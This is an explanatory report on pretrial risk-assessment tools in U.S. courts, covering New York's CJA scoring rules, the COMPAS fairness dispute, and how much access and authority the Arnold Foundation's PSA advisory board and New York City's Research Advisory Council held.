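# Outside scientific advisory councils for court risk tools, and what they suggest for frontier AI oversight

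## How pretrial risk scores work and why outside review was sought

A pretrial risk tool is a fixed scoring rule that uses a few facts about an arrested person to estimate the chance of a later event, usually a missed court date or a new arrest. Judges in many parts of the United States see this score when deciding whether someone waits for trial at home or in jail. The arithmetic is simple by the standards of modern machine learning. For sixteen years, New York City's tool consisted of six questions. Even so, the tools set off a long argument about accuracy, race and who should check them, and starting around 2018 some of their owners appointed outside scientists to advise on them. Companies and governments that set up independent boards for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, face similar choices about what to show outsiders and how much power to give them.

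### The release decision

Pretrial release is freedom between arrest and the end of the case. A judge usually rules on it at arraignment, the hearing where a defendant first answers the charge. In New York, the judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, called release on recognizance (ROR), release them under conditions such as supervision, set money bail, or order jail. State law allows bail and jail only for listed charges. *Bail Reform at Five Years* (Rempel, Lu and Monaghan, 2026) found that judges in New York City could legally set bail in only 34% of the cases arraigned in 2024.

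The governing statute, the New York State Senate's *Securing order; when required; alternatives available; standard to be applied*, requires a judge to decide whether the defendant poses a risk of flight to avoid prosecution, and then to choose the degree of control that will reasonably assure the defendant's return to court. In 2025 the state's highest court held that a judge had erred by jailing a defendant without making those findings. The New York State Unified Court System's *Reasons for a Securing Order* now offers judges suggested wording for these findings.

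New York's bail law officially excludes the chance of a new crime. Lawmakers left out "dangerousness" in 1970, according to the CUNY Institute for State and Local Governance's *The Dangers of Considering "Dangerousness"*. Federal judges set conditions both to secure appearance and to protect the community, as the monograph *The Bail Reform Act* explains. Vital City's *A Confusing Mess*, a view from the bench, says New York differs from the other 49 states and the federal government, and complains that successive amendments have let judges consider danger indirectly. The statute's list of factors does include a history of using firearms. The rule remains a campaign issue. In August 2026, the Republican candidate for governor called for a dangerousness standard, according to Fanelli (2026), *Blakeman touts 'dangerousness standard' in setting bail, claiming crime is up*.

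A tool built for New York therefore has to predict an outcome related to returning to court. The usual choice is failure to appear (FTA), a missed court date. New York City counts an FTA when the judge issues a warrant in response to the absence and does not stay it (put it on hold). Robinson and Koepke (2019) argue in *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* that this is a poor stand-in for flight. They write that very few people who miss court have fled, that most missed a bus, could not find childcare or misunderstood the schedule, and that simple reminders raise attendance a good deal. Tools that predict new crime have a similar weakness, because the data record arrests, which depend on where police look as well as on what people do.

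### From community ties to six questions

The Vera Institute of Justice's *Status Report* (1991) traces the idea of rating people for release to 1960. That year, Louis Schweitzer, a chemical engineer turned philanthropist, learned that New York's jails were holding thousands of people on minor charges because they could not pay a bail bondsman. Schweitzer hired a staff to find an alternative. The staff discovered that judges could already release people on recognizance but did so in under 1% of cases.

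The Manhattan Bail Project grew out of this in the early 1960s. According to the Vera Institute of Justice's *There Is No Other Like You*, Herb Sturz went cell by cell through the Tombs, a Manhattan jail, asking people why they were there. He concluded that a person's ties to the community were a better sign that the person would return to court than bail was. Project staff argued before judges for defendants' release, and researchers tracked the results. President Lyndon Johnson credited the work when he signed the federal Bail Reform Act of 1966, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable. The city's own version began in 1964, when probation officers started collecting the same kind of information and rating defendants for judges, according to the New York City Criminal Justice Agency (CJA), the nonprofit that has interviewed arrested people for the courts since 1973.

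For decades those ratings rested on community ties alone, and the evidence behind them was thin. Siddiqi (2004), in *CJA's New Release-Recommendation System*, noted that the last validation, a test of predictions against real outcomes, dated from 1974 and covered only Brooklyn. On cases from 2002 the old system barely separated the people CJA recommended for release, 10% of whom failed to appear, from those with a "qualified" recommendation, at 12%. In June 2003 CJA replaced it with a tool that also looked at court history. Siddiqi (2007), in *An Evaluation of CJA's New Release-Recommendation System*, set out the points:

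| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the defendant report a New York City area address? | +3 | −2 |
| Is there a working home telephone or cellphone? | +1 | −2 |
| Is the defendant in full-time work, school or training? | +1 | −1 or −2 |
| Does the defendant expect someone at arraignment? | +1 | −1 |
| Is the number of prior bench warrants zero? | +5 | −5 |
| Is the number of open cases zero? | +1 | −1 |

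The New York City Criminal Justice Agency (CJA) recommended release on recognizance (ROR) for defendants who scored +7 or above, called +3 to +6 a moderate risk, and did not recommend ROR below that. The question about earlier warrants has the largest effect on the score. A defendant with a Queens address, a phone, a full-time job, a relative in the courtroom, no other open case and no earlier warrant scores +12, the maximum. A single earlier warrant would lower that defendant's score to +2, moving them from the top category to the bottom one.

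The new tool sorted people better by risk. Among released defendants, the share CJA recommended rose from 27% to 42%, while the failure-to-appear rate in that group fell from 10% to 7%. The rate was 14% in the moderate group and 21% in the rest. Judges' overall use of release on recognizance barely changed, from 54% to 56%, but they released more of the people CJA recommended (77%, up from 61%) and fewer of those it did not (37%, down from 45%). Siddiqi could not tell whether judges were following the score or the score had come closer to what they would have done anyway.

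Siddiqi worked in CJA's research department, so the same organization had built the tool, provided it to judges and evaluated it, which was ordinary practice. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, cites a 2013 review by Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh of 19 American tools for predicting reoffending. For most of the tools, the reviewers found only one or two validity studies, often by the tools' developers.

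### What the performance figures measure

Anyone who does check such a tool has several measures to choose from, and they answer different questions.

The most common measure of a risk score's accuracy is the AUC, short for area under the curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who failed to appear in court has a riskier score than a randomly chosen person who appeared. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The six-question tool reached 0.670 on cases from 2014, according to *Updating the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Release Assessment* (2020), the report on its replacement by Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York. One commercial toolmaker quotes a rule of thumb that 0.70 is satisfactory and anything from 0.60 to 0.70 is low to moderate.

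AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every estimate a tool gives would make the estimates wrong but leave the AUC unchanged. Checking calibration would reveal the error, because calibration is how closely the predicted rate for a score matches the observed rate, overall or within a group. If a calibrated tool predicts a 20% chance of failure for a score, about 20 in every 100 people with that score fail.

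The false positive rate is the share of people the tool had not recommended for release among those who made every court date. It depends on the threshold, the score at which the recommendation changes, which is a policy choice separate from the statistical model. If CJA had recommended ROR at scores of +3 and up instead of +7 and up, the share of released defendants in Siddiqi's sample with a recommendation would have risen from 42% to about 64%, with no change to the points, the AUC or the FTA rate at any score. Whether that would have been wise depends on how many missed court dates one would accept to spare someone a needless night in jail. Robinson and Koepke call such questions political and moral, and it is hard to see how a statistician could answer them from the data.

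For all of these figures, evaluators have outcomes only for the people judges released, because a person in jail cannot miss a court date the way a free person can. Evaluators must estimate the outcomes for everyone else or leave those people out.

### Why fairness tests conflict

Suppose a tool sorts people into two bins. In both Group A and Group B, 40% of people in the high-score bin fail to appear in court, as do 5% of those in the low-score bin. The tool is calibrated for each group because a given score corresponds to the same failure-to-appear rate in both. The groups differ only in how many people land in each bin.

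| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scores | 400 | 100 |
| High scores, failed to appear | 160 | 40 |
| High scores, made every date | 240 | 60 |
| Low scores | 600 | 900 |
| Low scores, failed to appear | 30 | 45 |
| Low scores, made every date | 570 | 855 |
| Everyone who made every date | 810 | 915 |
| False positive rate | 240 / 810 = 29.6% | 60 / 915 = 6.6% |

If the threshold lies between the bins, a reliable person in Group A is more than four times as likely as a reliable person in Group B to not be recommended for release. The opposite error, recommending release for someone who then fails, is more common in Group B. Among people who failed, the tool had recommended release for 30 of 190 in Group A, or 16%, and for 45 of 85 in Group B, or 53%.

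A more sophisticated model would not remove the conflict. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a score can meet three fairness conditions at once only if prediction is perfect or the two groups fail at the same overall rate. The conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who fail, and the same average score in both groups for people who do not.

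A few lines of algebra show why. Let *p* be the share of a group that fails, *x* the average score of those who fail and *y* the average score of those who do not. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to *p*, so *p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, which rearranges to *y* = (1 − *x*) × *p*/(1 − *p*). The other two conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. If *p* differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only with perfect prediction, where *x* is 1 and *y* is 0. In the example, *p* is 19% for Group A and 8.5% for Group B, and the average score of people who made every court date is 15.4% in Group A and 7.3% in Group B.

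Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that risk estimates can approximately meet all three conditions only in cases close to one of the two exceptions. The result applies to any way of assigning risk, including a judge's own estimates, so it is not an argument for returning to intuition. They declined to recommend which condition to give up.

It is unclear whether New York falls under the equal-rates exception. In the 2014 data, Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York found FTA rates of 14.5% for released Black defendants and 9.9% for released white defendants. Yet Rempel and colleagues state that research in the city and across the state has consistently found no difference in court attendance by race or ethnicity. The discrepancy may come from the years studied or from adjustments for charge and record. The answer determines what a fair tool in New York could look like.

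### The COMPAS dispute

The public argument over these measures began in May 2016 with ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, which examined COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool from Northpointe, now Equivant. The reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45%) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%) as medium or high risk. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

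Northpointe rejected the charge of racial bias in Equivant's *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that among defendants with higher scores, similar shares reoffended, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants. Both sides used the same table but divided by different totals. The 805 Black defendants who had higher scores but did not reoffend were 45% of all Black defendants who did not reoffend. They were also 37% of the 2,174 Black defendants with higher scores, slightly below the 41% for white defendants. A separate reanalysis by Anthony Flores, Chris Lowenkamp and Kristin Bechtel, which Community Resources for Justice summarizes, found no evidence of predictive bias by race. The theorem applies because the rates of new arrest differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues used its conditions to describe the dispute, saying that the critics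 had shown that COMPAS failed the two balance conditions and its defenders had shown that it met calibration.

So both sides had calculated correctly. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system could look unbiased to the judge and biased to the defendant. Nearly all the attention also went to race, though COMPAS had a plainer fault in how it rated men and women. Among people it rated high risk, 61.2% of men but only 47.5% of women reoffended, so the same rating meant a lower risk for women. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) mentions earlier tests with a similar result, which found evidence of bias by gender but none of bias by race.

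The dispute is only indirectly relevant to a tool like New York's. Broward County used COMPAS mainly for pretrial release, but the reporters analyzed its scores for reoffending, not its score for failure to appear (FTA). How they got the data matters more to the history of outside review. They obtained the scores through a public records request to the sheriff. They had chosen Broward partly because Florida has strong open-records laws, and the same tool could have gone unexamined in a state with weaker ones.

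### The call for outsiders

After 2016, experts began asking third parties to test risk tools independently. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), a study of how COMPAS treats Hispanic defendants, describes itself as a response to that request. Civil rights groups wanted more than testing. *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, a statement from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights with 119 signatories, opens by urging courts to end money bail and release most accused people without using a risk tool. Its six principles are a fallback for places that use one anyway.

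Under those principles, a tool must help reduce racial disparities, must never recommend detention, and must express its forecast as a chance of success. Defense lawyers must be able to inspect and challenge a client's score, and the public must be able to see the factors, weights, thresholds and outcome data. Data scientists not paid by the designer should revalidate the tool at least once a year. The groups also wanted a funded community board with its own staff and scientific support. The board would be able to hold hearings and, with elected officials, pause or withdraw the tool.

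No validation can address part of the groups' objection. Robinson and Koepke pointed out that CJA was then rebuilding its tool on arrests from 2009 to 2015, and that the city's arrest practices were unconstitutional for part of that period. A model can fit such records closely and still carry the unfairness forward, and a reviewer who sees only the model and its error rates can't detect it.

"Outside review" can refer to at least four jobs, which differ in the reviewer's access (what they may see) and authority (what they may compel).

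An advisory council is a group of people invited by a tool's owner to advise on it. The council sees what the owner shares, and the owner is free to ignore its recommendations. The council that CJA consulted on its 2019 tool reviewed methods and results and asked for further analysis.

An auditor tests a tool against evidence and reports the result. ProPublica did this without the maker's consent. Auditors cannot order changes, and any pressure they exert comes from publishing their findings, so a private audit has little force.

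A regulator has legal authority. It can set binding conditions for every owner, demand records, and ban a tool that doesn't meet those conditions, even if the owner objects.

A court-appointed monitor checks whether one party is obeying an order or a settlement, usually after a lawsuit. The order defines what the monitor may see. The monitor reports to a judge, who enforces compliance.

The Leadership Conference's proposed board would have combined parts of these jobs. It would have held hearings, as an adviser might, and shared with elected officials a regulator's power to stop the tool.

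## The Arnold Foundation's research advisory board, from 2018

In July 2018, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, now called Arnold Ventures, appointed a board of seven outsiders to advise it on research into the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial risk tool it owned, and into pretrial release more broadly. About 40 states, counties and cities then used the PSA. The board's job was much narrower than the one the civil rights groups had proposed.

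### How the PSA works

The PSA uses nine facts about an arrested person to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear in court and one for a new arrest during release, and a flag for a raised chance of a violent arrest. The facts cover the person's age, current charge and past record, but not race or sex. Staff can score someone from court files, without the interview that New York's six questions required. The tool draws on roughly 750,000 cases from 300 American jurisdictions, according to *Advancing Pretrial Equity and Justice* by RTI International, a North Carolina research institute that has evaluated the PSA in several places.

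The points below come from *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR), an Arnold-funded project that supports places using the tool.

| Fact | FTA | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current charge is violent, and aged 20 or younger | – | – | 1 more |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
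| Earlier misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Earlier felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Earlier conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | – |
| Missed court date before that | 1 | – | – |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
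| Maximum | 7 | 13 | 7 |

A 21-year-old arrested for shoplifting, with another charge pending, one misdemeanor conviction and one missed court date last year, would get 4 points for failure to appear and 7 for new arrest. These convert to a 4 and a 5 on the six-step scale. The same person would get 2 points for violence, below the 4 required for a flag.

These results are not themselves recommendations. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* explains that local policymakers write a grid that matches scores to conditions of release. In Calaveras County, a small county in California, the *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* puts the 21-year-old at Level 2 of three. A 23-year-old with the same record would get two fewer points for new arrest, which would lower the score on that scale to 4 and the level to 1. Before using the grid, Arizona courts check for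 the violence flag or certain charges, either of which leads straight to a recommendation of maximum conditions if the judge releases the person.

Local officials choose the thresholds, but under APPR's *PSA Core Requirements* (2022) they may not alter the factors, points or scaling. Two counties can therefore give the same person identical scores but different recommendations. A board that advises only the foundation has no direct way to advise the people who write the grids.

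### The seven members and their remit

The foundation had announced an expansion three months earlier, in Arnold Ventures' *Arnold Foundation Seeks Partners for Expansion of Risk Assessment, Field-Shaping Research Agenda* (2018). More than 600 jurisdictions had asked about the PSA, and the foundation wanted a national provider to help about 200 of them adopt it. It also wanted researchers to spend five years in ten places testing the tool's accuracy, developing new algorithms, and building separate models for drunk driving, domestic violence and sex crimes.

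The board was to advise on this research. Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial Risk Assessment Now Available to All Interested Jurisdictions* (2018) named the original members, and the foundation posted an updated list in December 2019.

| Member | Position in July 2018 | Still listed in December 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Ronald Adrine | Retired judge, Cleveland Municipal Court | Yes |
| Alexandra Chouldechova | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon University | No |
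| Cathy O'Neil | Mathematician, author of *Weapons of Math Destruction* | No |
| Jim Sawyer | Executive director, National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies | Yes |
| Ilya Shpitser | Assistant professor, Johns Hopkins University | Yes |
| Jennifer Skeem | Professor, University of California, Berkeley | No |
| Sandra Susan Smith | Associate professor, University of California, Berkeley | No |

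The board was a mixed group. Adrine had brought the PSA into the Cleveland court, and Sawyer led an association whose members run such tools. Chouldechova had written *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, one of the papers that came out of the COMPAS dispute, and O'Neil had written a popular book attacking opaque scoring systems.

The foundation asked the advisory board to guide its research agenda, suggest topics, and review proposals and findings. A main task was to recommend improvements to proposals and identify which ones the foundation's own board should consider funding. In Arnold Ventures' *LJAF Forms Pretrial Research Advisory Board* (2018), the foundation said it wanted "greater transparency and objectivity."

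The advisers' stated remit gave them no authority over the PSA or its users. They could not change a point value, suspend the tool, or require anything of a court. The foundation did not promise them case data or records of how judges used the scores, and it did not commit to publishing or answering their advice. New York's council, by contrast, reviewed the methods and results behind a particular tool.

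By December 2019 the foundation had renamed the group the Pretrial Policy & Research Advisory Board. O'Neil and three of the four university researchers had left. The five newcomers were the sociologist Rosemary Barberet, the Kansas City prosecutor Kate Brubacher Murphy, the federal courts analyst Thomas Cohen, and Kristie Puckett Williams and Andrea Woods, both of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Woods had led the ACLU's work on pretrial risk tools, which "the ACLU opposes," according to the foundation's biography of Woods. To its credit, the foundation did not choose only supporters of the PSA. But the new board had less expertise in how risk scores work, and the foundation gave no reason for the departures.

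### What can be traced to the board

Arnold Ventures does not appear to have published the board's minutes, its recommendations or a list of the proposals it read, so no study can be identified as having won funding after the board's review. No member seems to have published an account of the work. The closest available evidence is a call for research on court attendance, with a January 2019 deadline. The foundation drew up its questions with guidance from "national pretrial experts," according to The Grant Plant's *Research on Improving Pretrial Court Appearance*, but the experts are not named.

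The research program went ahead on a smaller scale. According to APPR, RTI was the national research partner from 2019 to 2024 and studied six places instead of ten. RTI also had its own advisory board. APPR's *RTI International Research Advisory Board* (2021) lists thirteen members, none of whom had sat on the foundation's board. They included the criminologist Daniel Nagin, the law professor Sandra Mayson, and people who had been in jail awaiting trial. The members reviewed RTI's research and asked "tough questions," much as the foundation had wanted its own advisers to do in 2018.

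The PSA hardly changed. APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists the same nine factors and three outcomes, and there is no sign that anyone revised the points. Some definitions changed slightly. Under APPR's *PSA Scoring Manual* (2022), for instance, a missed court date does not count if the court cancels the warrant on the day it issues it. APPR calls such edits clarifications and credits them to feedback from the field. They can matter to a defendant, because recent missed dates account for up to four of the seven failure-to-appear points. Places that had already validated the tool locally could keep the 2020 rules.

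A 2023 study by RTI researchers seemed to call for a larger change to the PSA, whose new-arrest scale counts convictions and sentences from a person's whole life. The researchers rescored jail admissions in one large jurisdiction using only the last one to ten years of criminal history. A smaller proportion of Black people scored as high risk, and the tool predicted as well as before, according to the summary in APPR's *PSA Research*. APPR's current list of factors puts no time limit on convictions. It is unknown whether the foundation's board ever discussed adding one.

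The board last appears in 2023, in Arnold Ventures' call for proposals, *Pretrial Release Decisions, Conditions, and Services RFP*. The foundation discussed the call with applicants that June, according to its *Questions and Answers on Our Pretrial Justice RFP* (2023). Under the RFP, the board "may be called upon" to review select proposals, which had been one of its primary objectives in 2018. The foundation seems never to have announced an end date, and it may have dissolved the board quietly or stopped calling on it.

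### Evidence from Kentucky, Dane County and San Francisco

The board had no visible role in the best-known studies of the PSA. The first was a large revalidation in Kentucky. In *Public safety assessment*, DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues (2020) tested the tool on 164,597 cases from across the state and found that it predicted about as well as other tools that criminal justice agencies accept. It predicted new arrests equally well for Black and white defendants. For missed court dates, it gave Black defendants lower scores than white defendants who failed to appear at the same rate, an error that favored Black defendants. The researchers concluded that the difference did not lead to disparate impact. They worked at RTI on a grant from the foundation and first reported their results in April 2018, three months before the board existed.

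Later validations found the PSA moderately accurate. In Fulton County, Georgia, RTI tested it on more than 20,000 people and found an AUC of 0.62 for missed court dates and 0.65 for both kinds of arrest. New York's old six-question tool had reached 0.670, although the populations differ too much to rank the tools fairly. In Lucas County, Ohio, researchers could not reproduce the results of an earlier published evaluation. They also found more false positives among Black people than among others, as ProPublica had with COMPAS.

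Accurate scores are useful only if they improve decisions, and researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether the PSA did. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial. Clerks calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only when the case number ended in an even digit. Staff assigned the numbers in sequence, so this effectively randomized which scores the judge saw. Assignment ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the first analysis covered 1,891 cases from the first year, each with twelve months of follow-up.

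| | Judge did not see the PSA (943 cases) | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge required a signature but no cash | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New criminal activity | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent criminal activity | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The scores made almost no difference overall. They may have made the judge more lenient toward women and stricter toward men with high scores, but the team called this evidence only suggestive. The scores probably had little effect because the judge already responded to many of the same facts. Even when the judge never saw the PSA, people with higher scores tended to get harsher terms.

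The team's later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found that the PSA did not make the judge's cash-bail decisions more accurate, and that relying on the score alone would have done worse. Dane County is one place, but its result fits the wider research on decision aids in court, which Dyevre (2026) reviewed in *Man and Machine*, concluding that their effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions have been modest at most. The foundation paid for part of the Dane County work. The trial began about a year before the board did, so the board cannot have shaped the trial's design, and nothing suggests that the board advised on the grant.

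Police book people on charges that prosecutors may later drop, but the PSA has to use whatever charges exist at the time. A violent charge adds points, and under rules like Arizona's it can also raise the recommendation directly. In *The Impact of Overbooking on a Pre-Trial Risk Assessment Tool* (2020), Kristian Lum, Chesa Boudin and Megan Price used data from San Francisco's pilot of the PSA and found that charges that never led to a conviction had raised the recommended level of supervision in about 27% of cases. A defendant could not tell from an accuracy figure like AUC that this had happened.

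Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee (2020), in *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool*, also studied the PSA in San Francisco, but by interviewing five people, two of whom had past convictions. Five interviews are too few to show how well the tool performs. The paper's main contribution was the Handoff Tree, a design that would attach an error rate to every prediction and leave the decision to the judge when the uncertainty was too high. The board has no apparent connection to either San Francisco study.

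### The case against the tools and the reply

The most damaging criticism came from a former ally, the Pretrial Justice Institute. The Appeal's *Criminal Justice Group Drops Support for Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* reported that the Baltimore nonprofit had kept supporting risk tools as opposition grew. On February 7, 2020, the institute reversed its position in *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools*, writing that the tools "can no longer be a part of our solution."

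The Pretrial Justice Institute objected that the tools learn from biased data and carry the bias forward, and that they predict badly. It set out both objections more fully in *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessments*. In a passage reproduced in *PJI's New Anti-RAT Report*, the institute said the tools put a "veneer of scientific objectivity" on "very weak guesses."

The complaint about weak prediction is only partly right. In New Jersey, 9% of people with the lowest new-arrest score faced a new charge while on release, against 53% of those with the highest, which is far better than guessing. But most people are not at the extremes. In Fulton County, nearly 60% of the sample scored 1 or 2 on the new-arrest scale, and the tool can do little to predict which people with such similar scores will be arrested again. Robinson and Koepke had already made the complaint about biased data when discussing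 New York's records, and validation studies cannot settle it.

Defenders of the tools mostly compared them with the alternatives. Arnold Ventures' *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019) argued that existing practices such as bail schedules, which set bail by charge, were unfair and fell hardest on communities of color. *Pretrial Assessments*, from Sawyer's association, NAPSA, attributed the accusations mostly to "some special interest groups and the bail bond industry," along with a few academics. That poorly describes critics such as the Pretrial Justice Institute and the 119 groups that signed the civil rights statement.

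APPR cites studies of places that adopted the PSA, and most of these studies found more releases without more missed court dates or arrests. But these places usually changed several things at once. New Jersey nearly eliminated money bail in the same reform. In Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, the largest change came at a hearing held before anyone had calculated the PSA, and the researchers suggested that adopting the tool had changed the local culture. If so, the PSA may have helped by prompting officials to make other reforms, which would fit the Dane County finding that the scores themselves add little.

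The PSA kept spreading after the Pretrial Justice Institute's reversal. APPR's *Implementing the PSA* lists four states that use it statewide (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) and 148 counties and cities. Ninety-three of the 148 adopted it in 2021 or later, including three in 2026. A recent RTI study of seven counties, *Jurisdictional resource factors influencing adoption and implementation of the Public Safety Assessment*, found that places with an existing pretrial services program were generally more likely to adopt it.

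Local evaluators now do much of the checking. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights had asked that developers train a tool on local data or at least cross-check it against them. Because the PSA's points are fixed, local evaluators can only cross-check it, and Utah reviews its results every year. The UNM Institute for Social Research's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico* found that the tool was less able to sort people by their risk of violent crime and recommended telling judges more about the uncertainty. Multnomah County, Oregon, cautioned in its January 2026 validation that the PSA describes patterns among groups and cannot give the probability that a particular person will miss court. The grid in Calaveras County makes it easy to misread the score as an individual probability, because it labels an FTA score of 4 "73% Likely to Appear."

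## New York City's Research Advisory Council: members, access and documented influence

New York City's Research Advisory Council had a more practical task than the Arnold Foundation's board. Its seven members advised on a single tool, CJA's Release Assessment, while researchers were still rebuilding it. Most of the evidence about the council comes from the June 2020 technical report by Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York, the two research teams that rebuilt the tool. These teams had received the council's advice and had some reason to present it as useful. Their report is a long account of the statistics and mentions the council only at scattered points.

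### The organizations around the council

CJA works under contract with the Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice, which supported the update. Three outside organizations joined them. Luminosity, a small company led by Marie VanNostrand, specializes in pretrial research. The Crime Lab, led by Jens Ludwig, supplied data scientists with machine-learning experience. The nonprofit design firm ideas42, which applies behavioral science, redesigned the sheet of paper that judges receive. The five called themselves the Research Partnership and wanted to keep court attendance high, reduce pretrial detention where possible, and reduce racial and other disparities.

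The two research teams hired for the project, the Crime Lab and Luminosity, checked each other's work. They assembled the data together, then worked separately for several months to look for facts that predict a missed court date. Each team cut a list of about 2,000 candidate factors to between eight and ten before they compared results. The Crime Lab then led the modeling, and Luminosity independently confirmed the results. These checks provided protection against programming errors and statistical flukes in addition to the council. The council was probably more useful on questions of judgment, such as how to define a racial group.

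The partnership also held a public meeting at the start and consulted judges, prosecutors and defense lawyers throughout. *CJA's Updated Release Assessment* (Fox and Peterson, 2020) reports that CJA met with 16 organizations that serve people who have been arrested. With so many advisers, it is hard to trace most decisions to any one group.

### The seven members

The technical report gives a short biography of each member.

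| Member | Position listed in the 2020 report | Relevant background |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Barnes | Director of criminology, Western Australian Police | Uses machine learning to forecast criminal behavior |
| Michael Kearns | Professor of computer science, University of Pennsylvania | Machine learning and computational social science |
| Jon Kleinberg | Professor of computer science, Cornell University | Bias in algorithms; co-author of the proof that fairness tests conflict |
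| Kristian Lum | Lead statistician, Human Rights Data Analysis Group | Machine learning in criminal justice |
| Ojmarrh Mitchell | Associate professor of criminology, Arizona State University | Effects of race on sentencing |
| Vincent Southerland | Executive director, Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law, New York University | Former public defender and civil rights lawyer |
| Suresh Venkatasubramanian | Professor of computing, University of Utah | Algorithmic fairness; board member of the ACLU of Utah |

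The council knew more about how risk scores work than the Arnold board did, especially after that board lost most of its university researchers. Four of the council's seven members worked in computer science or statistics. The council had less experience running a court, and none of its members' biographies mentions work as a judge, prosecutor or pretrial officer, or time spent in jail awaiting trial. Southerland came closest to the daily use of these scores. As a young lawyer at the Bronx Defenders, a public defense office, he cited a client's assessment when it was favorable and questioned the calculation when it was not, according to *Broken Tools*, a 2022 NYU Law profile. Lum had worked with public defenders in New York and Philadelphia, according to the University of Chicago's Data Science Institute.

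The two research teams wrote that the members held "varied perspectives on release assessments," and the membership supports this. Lum co-wrote the San Francisco study that found overbooking had inflated the PSA's recommendations. Barnes worked for a police force and built forecasts of offending.

The New York City Criminal Justice Agency (CJA) called the council "independent" on its *Release Assessment* web page without defining the word. As far as the biographies show, no member worked for any of the five partners. But Kleinberg had already co-written a 2017 paper on judges and algorithms, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, with Ludwig, the head of the Crime Lab. ideas42 later cited the paper in its account of the redesign. Kleinberg's biography in the technical report doesn't mention this collaboration. Co-authorship is common in a small field and doesn't show that Kleinberg reviewed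 the Crime Lab's work leniently, but an owner claiming independence should disclose such connections.

### Access

CJA produced a file of everyone the police arrested and held for arraignment between 2009 and 2015, and the city's Department of Correction added jail records. Both went to the state's Division of Criminal Justice Services, which matched them to criminal histories, replaced names and numbers with pseudonymous codes, and removed the remaining identifying details. The state then sent the data to the two research teams, who reduced about 1.85 million arrest records to a working set of just over 1 million.

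The teams do not describe sending those records to the council. They say the council "reviewed analysis methods and results," asked for additional analysis, and advised on how the tool might affect racial, ethnic and other groups. The members may have seen more than this. But if they worked only from results, they would have depended on the teams to run any further tests, and could not themselves have done work like Lum's San Francisco study, which relied on records of individual cases.

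Timing also limited what the members saw. The teams had already cut the 2,000 candidate factors to a short combined list before bringing it to the council. The council could still suggest that a factor was missing, and it advised on how to turn the list into a model. It had no results from real use to examine, because CJA did not launch the tool until November 2019.

The council seems to have had no role after that. Fox, who ran CJA, and Peterson, who ran its research department, wrote that CJA would monitor the tool and validate it once enough cases had finished, but they gave the council no part in either task. CJA set up a Community Advisory Committee in January 2020, but its purpose was to connect agencies that support people with pending cases. Brown University's Data Science Institute, where Venkatasubramanian later worked, calls him a "past member" of the New York council. Outside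 researchers continued to study the tool without the council. For example, the Data Collaborative for Justice (2025) examined how often judges followed the recommendations.

### Authority and missing records

The council could not compel anything. The technical report describes its members as reviewing, requesting, consulting and guiding, but gives them no vote on the model, no power to delay the launch and no right to publish their views alongside the results. An appendix adds that participation "is not an endorsement" of the tool or the report. This disclaimer protected members who had doubts, but it also means readers cannot tell whether any of the seven thought the finished tool was good enough to use.

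Basic facts about how the council worked are missing from the public record:

- **Appointment.** The teams refer to the council's "creation" without naming the person or office that chose its members. CJA and the Mayor's Office are the obvious candidates.
- **Meetings.** No founding document, start date or schedule has turned up. According to ideas42's *Redesigning NYC's Pretrial Release Assessment* (2021), the wider project ran from 2017 to 2019.
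- **Pay.** The teams wrote that the members "generously contributed their expertise," which hints at unpaid work but does not rule out a fee.
- **Minutes and dissents.** Neither has turned up, so it is unclear whether the members spoke as a body or gave separate advice, and whether they disagreed.

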